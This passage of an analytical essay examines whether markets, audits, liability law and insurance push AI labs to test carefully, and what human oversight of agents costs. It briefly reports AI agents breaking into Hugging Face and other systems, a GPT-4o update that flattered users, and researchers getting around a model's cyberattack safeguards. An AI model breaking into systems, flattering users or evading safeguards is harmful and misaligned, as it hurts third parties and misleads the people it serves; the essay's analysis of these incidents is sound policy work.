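Firms that stay away from AI altogether mainly say that it does not apply to their business, rather than that they distrust it. The Census Bureau asked firms with no plans to use AI in the next six months why not, and let them choose several answers. In North Carolina, which is close to the national average on most of the survey's measures, 63 percent said AI did not apply to their business, according to the North Carolina Department of Commerce. Lack of knowledge and worries about privacy or security were each cited by 22 percent, while 13 percent thought the technology was not mature enough and 7 percent found it too expensive.

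European evidence is similar. The UK government's *AI Adoption Research* found that the barriers British firms cited most often were a lack of need and limited skills. Many firms worried about data security and accuracy, but these worries did not prevent or delay deployment for most of them. Cyprus Mail's *Firms boost AI use but skills shortages hold back progress* (2026) describes a euro area study which found that firms' characteristics, access to finance and national differences affected how far they adopted AI. However, the San Francisco Fed (2026) reports that some small American firms decided against AI for reasons that included concerns about its accuracy.

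Trust seems to matter more once a firm uses AI and is deciding whether to let it act alone. McKinsey's *State of AI trust in 2026* (2026) surveyed about 500 organisations in December 2025 and January 2026. Nearly two-thirds of respondents named security and risk as the top barrier to fully scaling agents, well ahead of regulation or technical limits. Seventy-four percent considered inaccuracy a highly relevant risk, and 72 percent said the same of cybersecurity. But the respondents were responsible for AI governance, risk or investment, so they are likely to think about risk more than their colleagues do. McKinsey also sells advice on these subjects.

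Mistakes appear to be common but mostly small. In McKinsey's 2025 general survey, 51 percent of respondents reported at least one negative consequence of using AI, and 30 percent reported one from inaccuracy, according to IDM. Only about 8 percent of organisations in the later trust survey reported an AI incident. The surveys asked different people different questions, but a likely reason for the gap is that few firms would call a wrong answer an incident if an employee caught it.

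Many people use AI without fully trusting it. Gillespie and colleagues at the University of Melbourne, working with the accounting firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries for *Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (2025). About two-thirds used AI regularly, but only 46 percent said they were willing to trust it.

A lab can earn a great deal before customers fully trust its systems, as Anthropic's revenue shows. Software was a convenient place to start because a firm can test code before relying on it. Greater trust would bring in new revenue from the work that customers still keep from agents, but the size of that market is unknown.

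### Reputation and the temptation to skip tests

The used-car problem, in which sellers of good cars leave the market because buyers cannot recognise a good car, comes from George Akerlof's *The Market for "Lemons"* (1970). Akerlof discussed ways around it, including guarantees and brand names. *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance* (1981), by Benjamin Klein and Keith Leffler, explains how a brand name can keep a seller honest. Customers pay the seller somewhat more than it costs to make a good product. A seller that cheats on quality saves money once but loses that extra profit on all later sales when customers find out. If price competition removes the extra profit, the seller loses nothing by cheating.

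For an AI lab, let C be what it saves by skipping proper tests, q the chance that customers catch it, and L the future profit it would then lose. The lab has a commercial reason to test if

qL > C.

In a race, skipping the tests also brings a lead worth V, so the condition becomes

qL > C + V.

Suppose that proper testing takes two months and costs $100 million, and that a good reputation earns the lab an extra $100 million of profit a month for 30 months, or $3 billion. If the lab skips the tests, there is a 50 percent chance that the model has a serious fault, an 80 percent chance that customers run into the fault, and a 50 percent chance that they then blame poor testing. The chance of being caught is therefore 20 percent, and the expected loss is 20 percent of $3 billion, or $600 million. The lab runs the tests because this loss is six times what it would save by skipping them.

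If a rival will deploy in a month, skipping the tests lets the lab deploy a month before the rival instead of a month after. In the earlier example of a new agent, a month's lead was worth about $0.9 billion after computing costs if customer loyalty was weak and $2.1 billion if it was strong. Weak loyalty also makes a good reputation less valuable, because customers will soon leave for a better model anyway. The extra profit from that reputation might last 15 months instead of 30.

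| Situation | Gain from skipping tests | Future profit at stake | Chance of being caught above which testing pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| No close rival | $0.1 billion | $3.0 billion | 3% |
| Close rival, weak loyalty | $1.0 billion | $1.5 billion | 67% |
| Close rival, strong loyalty | $2.2 billion | $3.0 billion | 73% |

With a 20 percent chance of being caught if it skips the tests, the lab runs them when it has no close rival and skips them when it has one. The threshold for testing is nearly the same whether or not customers are loyal, because loyalty raises the value of both the lead and a good reputation. An outside check that made a careless lab likely to be caught could lead the lab to test even when it has a close rival.

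The numbers are invented, but they show why reputation can work well in a settled industry and fail in a race. A lab that needs to raise money by the spring may care little about profits two years away, which lowers L. If a lab expects the next lead to be permanent, its V is very large, and it may also expect customers to have nowhere else to go after a scandal.

### If careless developers are found out

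The race model by Han and colleagues includes a version of this trade-off. In every round, customers may find out that a developer is careless and refuse its product. The developer then earns nothing in that round, and a rival that has not been caught takes the whole market. The market is worth 4 points a round, and safety costs a careful developer 1 point. A careless developer works 1.5 times as fast as a careful one, so it normally wins 60 percent of the market when the two compete.

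The table applies the formulas from the paper to one round, leaving out the final prize and the risk of a setback.

| Developer and rival | Points if careless developers are never found out | Points if they are found out half the time |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Careful developer, careless rival | 0.6 | 1.8 |
| Careless developer, careful rival | 2.4 | 1.2 |
| Both careless | 2.0 | 1.5 |

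If customers never find out which developers are careless, a careless developer earns more than a careful one, whatever its rival does. If they find out half the time, a careful developer does better than a careless one against a careless rival, because it gains the customers its rival loses. A developer equally likely to face either kind of rival then earns an average of 1.4 points by being careful and 1.35 by being careless. Being careful earns more once the chance of being found out passes about 49 percent. With a 40 percent risk of a setback, that threshold falls to about 25 percent.

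Those results are for a long race, in which revenue along the way matters most. In a short race, it hardly matters whether customers find out that a developer has been careless. With the paper's figures of a 10,000-point prize and 100 rounds, a careless developer facing a careful one can expect the equivalent of 150 points a round from the prize and 2.4 from customers, before the risk of a setback. Even if customers always found out, it would lose less than 2 percent of its expected earnings. The setback risk needed for care to prevail would fall only from about 78 to 76 percent. Han and colleagues also tried a harsher penalty, under which a developer caught once loses its revenue in every later round, but it made no difference in a short race.

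Customers in this model can refuse a careless developer's products but cannot take the final prize from it. If a careless developer lost the prize to its careful rival whenever it was found out before the end, a 24 percent chance of being found out would be enough for care to prevail at a setback risk of 60 percent, where carelessness would otherwise spread. Whether customers could take the prize away depends on what it is. They could deny a lab a large share of the business market, but they would have little influence over a lab whose prize was a model that speeds up its own research.

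### When markets reward care

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) describes when market forces lead a company to develop its products responsibly. The company must know how safe its product is. Buyers must know too, either before the release or from the harm they see afterwards, and they must refuse unsafe products or pay less for them. The company must also expect to deal with its customers and regulators for long enough that their opinion of it matters. The three researchers, all at OpenAI at the time, thought the incentives for responsible development were weaker in AI than in other industries.

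A company that was certain to be first would still invest in safety, as far as customers, courts and regulators made it worthwhile. With rivals close behind, it would invest less, and the rivals would respond by cutting their own safety work. Askell and colleagues argue that this could continue until winning was worth almost nothing. They compare it with a price war, which also hurts all the companies involved but, unlike a race to cut safety, benefits customers.

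Drug companies also gain from reaching the market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues argue that the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in established industries bear more of the cost of their failures. On this view, competition is dangerous in AI mainly because these pressures are still weak.

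Askell and colleagues present this as a pessimistic scenario. They assume that being first brings at least a moderate advantage, which they say may not be true of AI, and they treat companies as caring only about profit, which they don't believe.

### Where reputation fails

Buyers cannot learn much about rare disasters from experience. Suppose one lab has a 1 percent chance of causing a catastrophe each year, and a more careful lab has a 0.1 percent chance. The first lab has a 95 percent chance of a clean record after five years, and the second has a 99.5 percent chance. Customers who saw two clean records would have almost no reason to prefer the careful lab, although it is ten times safer. If they waited for a disaster to tell the labs apart, they would find out too late. The labs may not know the difference either. Askell and colleagues point out that neural networks are hard to interpret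 even for experts, so an overconfident company may underinvest in safety without meaning to cheat anyone.

A company also cannot lose more than it has. If a lab worth $1 trillion caused $5 trillion of damage, its owners would bear at most a fifth of the cost, however angry its customers were.

Much of the harm can fall on people who never bought the product. Askell and colleagues give the example of software that helps courts decide whom to release before trial. Its mistakes are more likely to hurt the accused than the authority that paid for it. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, the harm fell on another company rather than on OpenAI's users. Customers may even prefer less protection for outsiders, because a safeguard against cyberattacks benefits strangers but occasionally blocks the customer's own legitimate requests.

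Users can also trust a system too much. Fluent writing makes a wrong answer look competent, and someone who has checked a hundred correct answers may stop checking. In the survey by Gillespie and colleagues, about two-thirds of employees who used AI said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy, and more than half had made mistakes at work because of AI. Such mistakes don't damage the lab's reputation if nobody notices them or if an employee takes the blame.

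Agreeable systems are a particular problem because users tend to like them. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence*, Cheng and colleagues (2025) ran two experiments with 1,604 people who asked AI systems about personal conflicts. Participants who received flattering answers became more convinced that they were right and less willing to repair the relationship. They also rated those answers higher, trusted the system more, and were more willing to use it again.

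In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model excessively agreeable. Some expert testers had felt that something was slightly off, but the users who tried the update seemed to like it, and OpenAI went ahead. After public complaints, it withdrew the update within days. Concern for its reputation can make a company correct a fault once the fault is obvious, but a milder version of this one might have raised both user satisfaction and sales.

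A company's failure can also damage its competitors' reputations. One robotaxi accident, for example, can make passengers wary of every driverless car. Han, Pereira and Lenaerts warn in *Modelling and Influencing the AI Bidding War* that neglecting safety in a race could lead people to reject AI in general. Suppose a careless lab causes an accident that costs it and four competitors $10 billion in future profits, divided equally. The careless lab loses only $2 billion, while the other four lose $8 billion between them, even if they were careful. A careful lab is better off if customers can recognize that it is safer and choose it instead, as they do in the model by Han and colleagues.

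### Whether safety sells

Anthropic's "race to the top" depends on customers being able to tell which labs are careful, because rivals have little commercial reason to copy a careful lab if its care doesn't win customers. Firms are the most promising customers for this strategy because they have more to lose from a bad agent than someone asking for a recipe has from a bad answer. They can also run trials, hire security reviewers and negotiate contracts.

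Some buyers appear willing to pay extra for a model they expect to make fewer mistakes. By 2025, firms were spending more on Anthropic's language models than on OpenAI's, and customers on the Vercel platform apparently kept paying for Claude where mistakes are serious, even as they moved other work to cheaper open models. But Claude was also very good at writing code, so this evidence does not show whether customers chose it for its reputation for safety or for its ability.

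McKinsey found that organisations spending at least $25 million on responsible AI were far more likely to report large benefits from AI, including an effect on operating profit of more than 5 percent. It concluded that such spending helps create value. But the benefits could just as easily explain the spending, since a company that already profits from AI can afford a larger safety budget and has more systems to supervise. The finding also concerns companies that use AI, so it is little evidence of whether investing in safety is profitable for the labs that make it.

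The incidents of 2026 were a rough test of whether customers punish failures. OpenAI's revenue stalled in the autumn, after the attack on Hugging Face, while Anthropic's kept growing. Customers may not have been moving to the safer company, because Anthropic had disclosed break-ins by its own models too, and insiders blamed OpenAI's slowdown on a disappointing new model.

A company that sells itself as safe may also lose more from a safety failure. Askell and colleagues note that the link between safety failures and lost reputation may not be simple, and cite a 2006 study by Rhee and Haunschild of car recalls in the United States, which found that carmakers with a good reputation lost more market share after a recall than those with a poor one. The prospect of such a loss could make Anthropic more careful than its rivals, but it could also make the company more reluctant to disclose a fault.

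The strategy also requires rivals to copy the careful company. In *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings*, Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues (2020) simulated the game by Han and colleagues on networks in which a few developers have many competitors and most have only a few. Careless development was much less common there than when every developer competed with every other, and the researchers suggest that influencing a small minority of developers could change how all of them behave. This is encouraging for a prominent lab that wants to set an example, but the leading American labs all compete with one another, which is closer to the arrangement in which carelessness was more common.

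In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. The pledge may have mattered to some buyers, but dropping it did no visible damage to sales, and revenue still rose steeply over the following months. Most businesses buy Claude to get work done with few mistakes, and a promise about a future, more dangerous model does not make the current one more reliable.

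## Audits, liability and insurance

Concern for its reputation often isn't enough to make an AI lab careful, because buyers can't see how well the lab tested its system and people who aren't its customers bear some of the damage. Auditors, courts and insurers can each make carelessness more expensive. An auditor examines a lab's work and reports on it, a court can make the lab pay for harm it has caused, and an insurer charges the lab in advance for harm the lab may cause.

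### How good an audit has to be

In the earlier invoice example, buyers couldn't tell whether an agent's error rate was 0.2 or 4 percent, so they had a clerk check everything and would pay no more than $2 an invoice for the agent. An auditor could test the agent and tell buyers which error rate it had.

Suppose that half the agents on the market are good and half are bad, and that the auditor passes 95 percent of the good ones. If it also passes 2 percent of the bad ones, an agent that passes is 98 percent likely to be good, and buyers can drop the clerk and pay up to $2.22. If it passes 20 percent of the bad ones, an agent that passes is only 83 percent likely to be good. Mistakes are expensive enough that they would then cost an average of $8.60 an invoice without the clerk, so buyers would keep the clerk and the good lab would earn nothing extra from passing the audit.

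Auditors have a reason to be lenient when the company they examine chooses and pays them. In the Indian state of Gujarat, industrial plants hired their own pollution auditors, who reported that 7 percent of plants exceeded a limit on airborne particles, when 59 percent actually did. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment that assigned auditors to some plants at random, paid them from a central fund, and had other inspectors repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the limit, and the plants then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it doesn't show how much of the improvement came from the new way of paying.

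### What the Illinois audit covers

In July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed SB 315, the first American state law to require outside audits of frontier labs, according to *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) contrasts it with earlier laws, which generally rely on what developers report about themselves.

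The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which preceded the governor's signature, applies to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Each company must publish a framework explaining how it handles catastrophic risks, meaning those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property in one incident. An outside auditor must check every year whether the company has complied.

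The lab pays the auditor, but the payment can't depend on the result, and neither may have a financial interest in the other. These rules stop a lab from buying a particular verdict, but it can still hire a more lenient auditor the next year. That gives an auditor who wants to keep a large client a reason to be lenient.

The auditor is entitled to all materials reasonably necessary for the audit, including unredacted documents. But the lab can require the auditor to read them on its premises, and can restrict copying and note-taking. The lab must publish the auditor's report within 30 days, with redactions for trade secrets and security. Some secrecy is sensible, since a full account of a model's weaknesses would help attackers, but it also makes the report harder for a buyer to judge.

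The larger limitation of the Illinois audit is that the auditor checks whether a lab followed the law and a framework the lab wrote itself, so a lab that promised little and kept its promises could pass. The audit is also annual, while leading labs release models every few weeks, so a model may be on sale for months before an auditor looks at how the lab tested it. This makes the audit better suited to catching a lab that habitually breaks its promises than to stopping one hasty release.

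### Other laws and their penalties

None of the four American laws in the table was in force in early December 2026, although all had been signed.

| Law | Main requirement | When it applies | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois SB 315 | Large labs publish a safety framework and hire an outside auditor every year | Law takes effect 1 January 2027; framework and audits required from 1 January 2028 | Up to $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
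| New York RAISE Act | Large labs register, publish a safety framework and report serious incidents | 1 January 2027 | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| California SB 813 | The state sets criteria for approving expert auditors; labs need not hire them | 1 January 2027; criteria due by 1 January 2028 | None for labs; an auditor can lose its approval |
| California AB 1405 | Auditors register and stay independent of the companies they audit | Registration compulsory from 1 January 2029 | Removal from the register, referral to the Attorney General |
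| EU AI Act, rules for general-purpose models | Developers document their models; those whose models pose systemic risks also test them and report serious incidents | Duties since August 2025, enforcement since August 2026 | Up to 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, or 24 in some cases, according to the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act*. The state doesn't require an outside audit, but it has set up a centre at Binghamton University to evaluate advanced systems and help review developers' frameworks. The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* reports that the centre has $55 million in donations and capital, so it doesn't depend on fees from the developers it examines.

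California's laws are mainly about the auditors. SB 813, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), doesn't require developers to hire an approved auditor. A lab might still hire one, because a court hearing a claim for harm can consider that an audit took place. AB 1405 is meant to keep auditors independent. An early draft would have barred auditors from taking a job with an audited company for 12 months after the audit. The official digest of the final law, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), mentions a ban only while the auditor is taking part in the audit.

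State fines are tiny compared with the value of a lead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment cut New York's fines from $10 million and $30 million to $1 million and $3 million. At its October run rate, Anthropic earned $1 million in under seven minutes. The state laws are therefore more likely to influence a release by exposing a lab's failures to customers and courts than by fining it.

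The European Commission has much stronger powers. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents from developers of general-purpose models, evaluate a model itself or through experts it appoints, order a developer to reduce a risk, and restrict a model or have it withdrawn from the EU market. A fine of 3 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue would be only about $140 million, but 3 percent of a year's revenue at the October run rate would be $2.4 billion. That is more than a month's lead was worth in the earlier example, even with loyal customers. The Commission also has to find the violation first, so a 10 percent chance of a $2.4 billion fine deters a lab about as much as a guaranteed fine of $240 million.

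Congress could still override the state rules on audits. The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July 2026, would bar states from imposing new auditing, risk transparency and incident reporting duties on developers. In November one of its sponsors proposed letting stricter state laws stand, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The full text of that version hadn't appeared by the end of the month.

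### Strict liability and negligence

A court acts when someone who has suffered harm sues, so it doesn't need to examine a lab before a release. Under *strict liability*, the lab pays for the harm its system causes, however careful it was. Under *negligence*, it pays only if it took less than reasonable care.

Suppose an accident would do $1 billion of harm, and a lab can test for one month, two months or not at all. Testing for one month gives the lowest total of testing costs and expected harm, so the court treats it as reasonable care. Amounts in the table are in millions of dollars.

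| Testing | Cost of testing | Chance of accident | Expected harm | Lab's expected cost, strict liability | Lab's expected cost, negligence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 10% | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| One month | 20 | 4% | 40 | 60 | 20 |
| Two months | 50 | 2% | 20 | 70 | 50 |

Both rules lead the lab to test for a month, but they affect its decision to release the model differently. If the model would earn $40 million before these costs, the lab would lose $20 million on average by releasing it under strict liability, so it would not release it. Under negligence it would gain $20 million, because the victims of any accident would bear the loss.

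Strict liability also requires less information than negligence. Under strict liability, a court needs to know only what caused the harm and how large it was. For negligence, it must also know how the lab tested and how much testing was reasonable, which is hard to judge if every lab is hurrying. If every lab tests for only a week, a court that relies on common practice will accept a week of testing. Audit reports could help courts judge negligence. SB 315 creates no new right to sue, but it leaves other legal duties in place, and a published report that a lab ignored its own framework would be useful to a claimant.

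The EU has moved towards strict liability for software. Its new Product Liability Directive, which member states had to write into national law by 9 December 2026, treats software, including AI, as a product. People can claim for injury, damage to property and lost data without proving that the maker was careless, but they still have to show that the product was defective. Companies can't use the directive to claim for their own losses.

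A lab with a close rival may skip testing under either rule. If a month of testing also means losing a month's lead, the lab will skip it under strict liability once the lead is worth more than $40 million, and under negligence once it is worth more than $80 million. The lead in the earlier example was worth at least $900 million after computing costs.

*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models this problem with two firms and two periods. Each firm can deploy immediately or spend the first period on private tests, which may give the wrong answer. Deployment shows whether a system is safe, and a firm withdraws an unsafe one in the second period. A firm that deploys first gets a larger share of the market.

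They find that if a firm without a rival had to pay for all the harm its system causes, it would hold back systems that are worth releasing, because it receives only part of the benefit. Its incentives are right when it bears the same share of the harm as it receives of the benefit. For example, a lab that keeps $1 of every $4 its model is worth should pay a quarter of the damage.

With two firms, even that level of liability may not prevent a race. Premature deployment is more likely when the first-mover advantage is large and the two systems are similar. Similar systems tend to be safe or unsafe together, and a head start is worth most when the rival's product is also safe and will compete for the same customers. But similarity can also delay deployment. If private tests are poor, each firm may wait for the other to deploy and reveal whether both systems are safe, so too few deploy. Choi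 and colleagues conclude that where governments can't reduce the first-mover advantage, direct rules such as the EU's may be justified.

### When the damage exceeds the company's assets

A company can't pay more in damages than it has. Suppose an accident would do $50 billion of damage, a lab has $5 billion, and an $80 million test would cut the chance of an accident from 2 to 1 percent. The test is well worth running because it prevents $500 million of expected damage. But the lab would go bankrupt in any such accident and lose only its $5 billion. Under strict liability, the test therefore saves the lab 1 percent of $5 billion, or $50 million, which is less than the test costs, so the lab skips it.

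In general, a lab under strict liability buys a precaution only if

(reduction in the chance of an accident) × (the smaller of damage and assets) > cost.

A lab cannot pay more in damages than its assets are worth, so liability gives it no extra incentive to prevent harm beyond that amount. Economists call a company that cannot pay for all the harm it causes *judgment-proof*. Steven Shavell analysed this problem in *The Judgment Proof Problem* (1986).

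Negligence works better in this case. A lab that runs the test has met the standard and owes nothing, while a lab that skips it faces a 2 percent chance of losing $5 billion, an expected loss of $100 million. A lab would therefore pay $80 million for the test. This works only if the court knows that the test was available and that a reasonable lab would have run it.

The leading labs are worth far more than $5 billion. Investors valued Anthropic at $1.1 trillion when it listed its shares, and they would lose much of that after a disaster, even if the victims never received it. That gives the owners a reason to be careful even about harms that would cost more than the company has in cash. A small company that adapts an open-weight model may have only a few million dollars to lose, so liability stops adding to its caution at a much lower level of damage. No company's assets would be enough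 to cover a catastrophe that destroyed everything, including the courts.

### How insurance could price the risk

Insurance replaces the cost of a possible lawsuit with a premium due now. In the strict liability example, an insurer that adds 25% to expected claims for its own costs and profit would charge $125 million to a lab that did no testing and $50 million to one that tested for a month. Spending $20 million on testing would immediately cut the lab's premium by $75 million, which could matter even to a lab that isn't much worried about a lawsuit three years away.

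An insurer that can't tell how carefully each lab tested must charge them all the same premium, so a lab saves nothing by testing. Insurance can then make accidents more likely, because a lab insured against the cost of an accident has less reason to prevent one. Insurers limit this problem by inspecting their customers and leaving them to pay the first part of any loss.

A lab that can go bankrupt also has little reason to buy enough insurance. In the $50 billion example, fully insuring an untested model would cost at least $1 billion, but without insurance the lab expects to lose only $100 million. If the law required $20 billion of cover, the fair premium would be $400 million without the $80 million test and $200 million with it, so the lab would run the test. The United States has required nuclear reactor operators to carry insurance since 1957. They also contribute to a shared fund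 after a serious accident, but the law caps their total liability, so they don't bear the full cost of the worst disasters either.

Insurers may not want to sell that much cover. Suppose 10,000 firms each have a 1 percent chance a year of losing $1 million because of an AI mistake. If the mistakes are independent, claims will nearly always total between $70 million and $130 million a year. If all the firms use the same model and one fault affects them together, claims still average $100 million a year, but the insurer pays nothing in 99 years out of 100 and $10 billion in the other. It would need to keep a very large reserve for that year. Insurers also have few past claims from which to estimate the 1 percent, and the model will probably change before they have more.

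Some insurers have sought to exclude AI-related losses from their policies. In November 2025 the Financial Times reported that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to do this in some business policies, although AIG said it had no plans to use the exclusions yet. Verisk, which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued optional exclusions for generative AI that took effect in January 2026.

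Other insurers sell specialised cover for AI. Munich Re has insured the performance of AI systems since 2018. In 2025 Armilla, a Canadian company, began offering policies through Lloyd's of London for claims that arise when an AI tool performs worse than expected. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up, combines insurance for AI agents with a standard, AIUC-1, under which outsiders test an agent before it gets a certificate. Insurers can use such a standard to charge careful companies less.

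These products mostly cover ordinary failures at the firms that sell or use AI tools. Cover for the frontier labs appears to be small. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though another of its sources disputed even that figure. By comparison, Illinois counts a loss of property as catastrophic only when it exceeds $1 billion.

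### Objections and replies

Compliance costs may protect the largest companies from competition. In *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026), Matt Schruers, who heads a trade association of technology companies, argues that differing state rules are especially expensive for small businesses. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute worries that the big labs will form a "safety cartel" that decides which risks are acceptable and who may compete. He told Tom's Hardware (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*) that the labs' fears are often genuine, but that cheap Chinese models also threaten their business.

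The main audit and framework duties in Illinois and New York avoid much of this by applying only to companies with more than $500 million of revenue. If an audit cost $5 million, that would be 1 percent of revenue for a company at the threshold and less than 0.01 percent for Anthropic. But the threshold also exempts companies with few assets, which liability deters least. The cost the industry complains about is also uncertain. Schruers's association estimates that overriding state AI laws would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions.

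Customers may also take a clean audit as proof that a system is safe, and check the system's work less. To guard against this, California's SB 813 requires the state to publish a notice that its criteria are not an endorsement of any AI system, though few buyers will read it. Under the bill, an audit also doesn't settle a lawsuit in the developer's favour. An audit report would be more useful if it stated which tests the auditor ran and which it couldn't run. The Illinois report must at least describe the auditor's methods and the information reviewed.

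The timetable supports the objection that law is too slow. Illinois audits begin in 2028 and California's registration requirement begins in 2029. By then, the labs will have replaced their current models many times. The Utah legislator Doug Fiefia called three years "a lifetime in AI" when speaking about a proposed ban of that length on new state rules.

Supporters reply that these laws don't prescribe particular tests, so labs can update their methods without waiting for a legislature. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls mandatory transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can. The same flexibility lets a lab weaken its promises when a rival gets close, as Anthropic did in February 2026. From 2028, Illinois will require a lab that does this to publish the change and its reasons within 30 days, but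 the lab won't need anyone's permission.

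## The cost of keeping control of systems that act on their own

An agent is worth more to its user the more it can do without asking. People keep control of it by approving some of its actions, limiting what it can access and checking its work, all of which takes time the agent was supposed to save. Auditors, courts and insurers can make losing control more expensive for a company, but they don't reduce the work of keeping it.

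### What checking costs

A person may take ten seconds to approve an action, but the agent may wait an hour if that person is in a meeting. The user can avoid the wait by giving permission in advance, but then a bad action takes effect before anyone sees it. Limiting what an agent can access involves a similar choice. An agent that can't open a company's customer records can't delete them, but it also can't repair a fault that appears only in those records.

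Checking an agent's work can take far longer than producing it. Suppose an agent repairs a piece of software in six minutes, and a person needs an hour to check the repair. In an eight-hour day, the agent can finish 80 repairs, but one reviewer can check only eight. Without hiring more reviewers, the company can release more than eight repairs a day only by letting some through unchecked. If five percent of repairs contain a serious error and the reviewer catches nine out of ten errors in the work she checks, most of the errors that reach users will be in the unchecked repairs.

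| Share of repairs checked | Repairs finished per day | Undetected errors per day | Undetected errors per 100 repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 8 | 0.04 | 0.5 |
| 50% | 16 | 0.44 | 2.8 |
| 25% | 32 | 1.24 | 3.9 |
| 10% | 80 | 3.64 | 4.6 |

Cutting the checked share from 100 to 10 percent raises output tenfold and undetected errors 91-fold, with the same amount of work for the reviewer. If a repair is worth $100, an extra unchecked repair is worth making as long as a serious error costs less than $2,000. A company should therefore let the agent run at full speed if a serious error costs $500, but check everything if it costs $10,000.

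The company can do better by choosing which repairs to check. If eight of the 80 repairs affect payments and contain half of all errors, having a reviewer check those eight reduces undetected errors from 3.64 to 2.2 a day. But the company has to know in advance where the dangerous errors will be.

Competition makes careful checking harder to afford. A company that checks all of its system's work needs ten reviewers to match the output of a rival that has one reviewer and checks a tenth of its system's work. Customers see the difference in price and speed at once, but they may not notice the rival's extra errors for months.

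### Code review at a company that doubled its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers the goal of doubling their output within a year by using AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. The company measured output in *pull requests*, proposed code changes that a colleague normally reviews before they become part of the product.

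The average active developer went from 21.2 pull requests a month to 44.3. The company's total rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level, but the number of reviewers rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle.

The company kept up mainly by having AI do more of the reviewing. The share of pull requests that AI reviewed rose from about 19 to 84 percent, while the share that a person reviewed fell from 89 to 68 percent. People still reviewed more than twice as many pull requests as before, but on these figures, the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. The share of pull requests on which a human reviewer wrote a comment also fell, from about 39 to 21 percent, and most of the additional human reviews were approvals without comment.

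The changes don't appear to have caused a sudden drop in quality. Developers did not have to undo a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to open a bug fix soon after an AI-written change than to open a new feature. He and colleagues point out that these measures miss many defects and don't show whether the code will be hard to maintain. For example, they would probably miss an error in a calculation that runs once a year.

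Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20 percent longer to get from first human review to approval than others of similar size by the same author. The company was an unusually favourable case because it had many new projects, where the gains were largest, and no limit on spending for AI tools. A company with older software might get less extra output for the same loss of human review.

Human review has also fallen in some open-source AI research. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found that people reviewed about 80 percent of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, a share that barely changed between early 2024 and mid-2026. For "fleet operators", who apparently run many agents at once, the share fell from about 50 percent before agents came into use to below 30 percent. Because their share was already lower before agents, AI can't account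 for the whole difference between the two groups.

AI code review could in principle remove the bottleneck. If it cut the reviewer's time on each repair from an hour to six minutes without missing more errors, she could check all 80 repairs in the earlier example. But *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), a survey of developers, found no evidence that AI review had solved the problem of volume. AI review could still be helping, because the teams that adopt it may be the ones that had too much to review in the first place.

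### What a company can undo after release

A company needs to do less checking before a release if it can reverse the release. Suppose a fault in a model does $1 million of damage a day and the developer discovers it after five days. If the model runs only on the developer's own servers, the developer can switch it off, and the damage stops at $5 million. If the developer has published the weights, users have to replace their own copies. If use of the faulty copies halves every month, the fault does about another $43 million of damage. Some people may also keep the old version because of the fault, for instance to plan cyberattacks.

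Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and its less restricted version, Mythos 5, on 9 June 2026. On 12 June, the US government applied export controls that barred foreign nationals from using either model, inside or outside the country. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available again the next day, 19 days after the suspension.

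The government acted after learning that researchers at Amazon had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Anthropic, assessing a fault in its own product, says the technique exposed no ability unique to its new models and that several weaker ones could find the same software flaws. The suspension clearly had a different cause from the incidents later that summer, because the government was worried about what people might do with the model rather than what it might do on its own.

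The suspension cost Anthropic nearly three weeks of sales of its newest model. Anthropic also added a safeguard that blocks the reported technique in over 99 percent of cases but stops harmless coding requests more often than before. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic’s AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* notes that the company had opened Mythos to more than 150 organisations earlier that month. The ability to suspend a hosted model makes it safer, but also gives those customers a reason not to depend on it. A customer running an open-weight model would have kept working, and the government would have had no simple way to stop it.

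Being able to withdraw a system is most useful against faults that do damage slowly, and helps little if an agent can break into another company in an afternoon.

### What the incidents of 2026 cost

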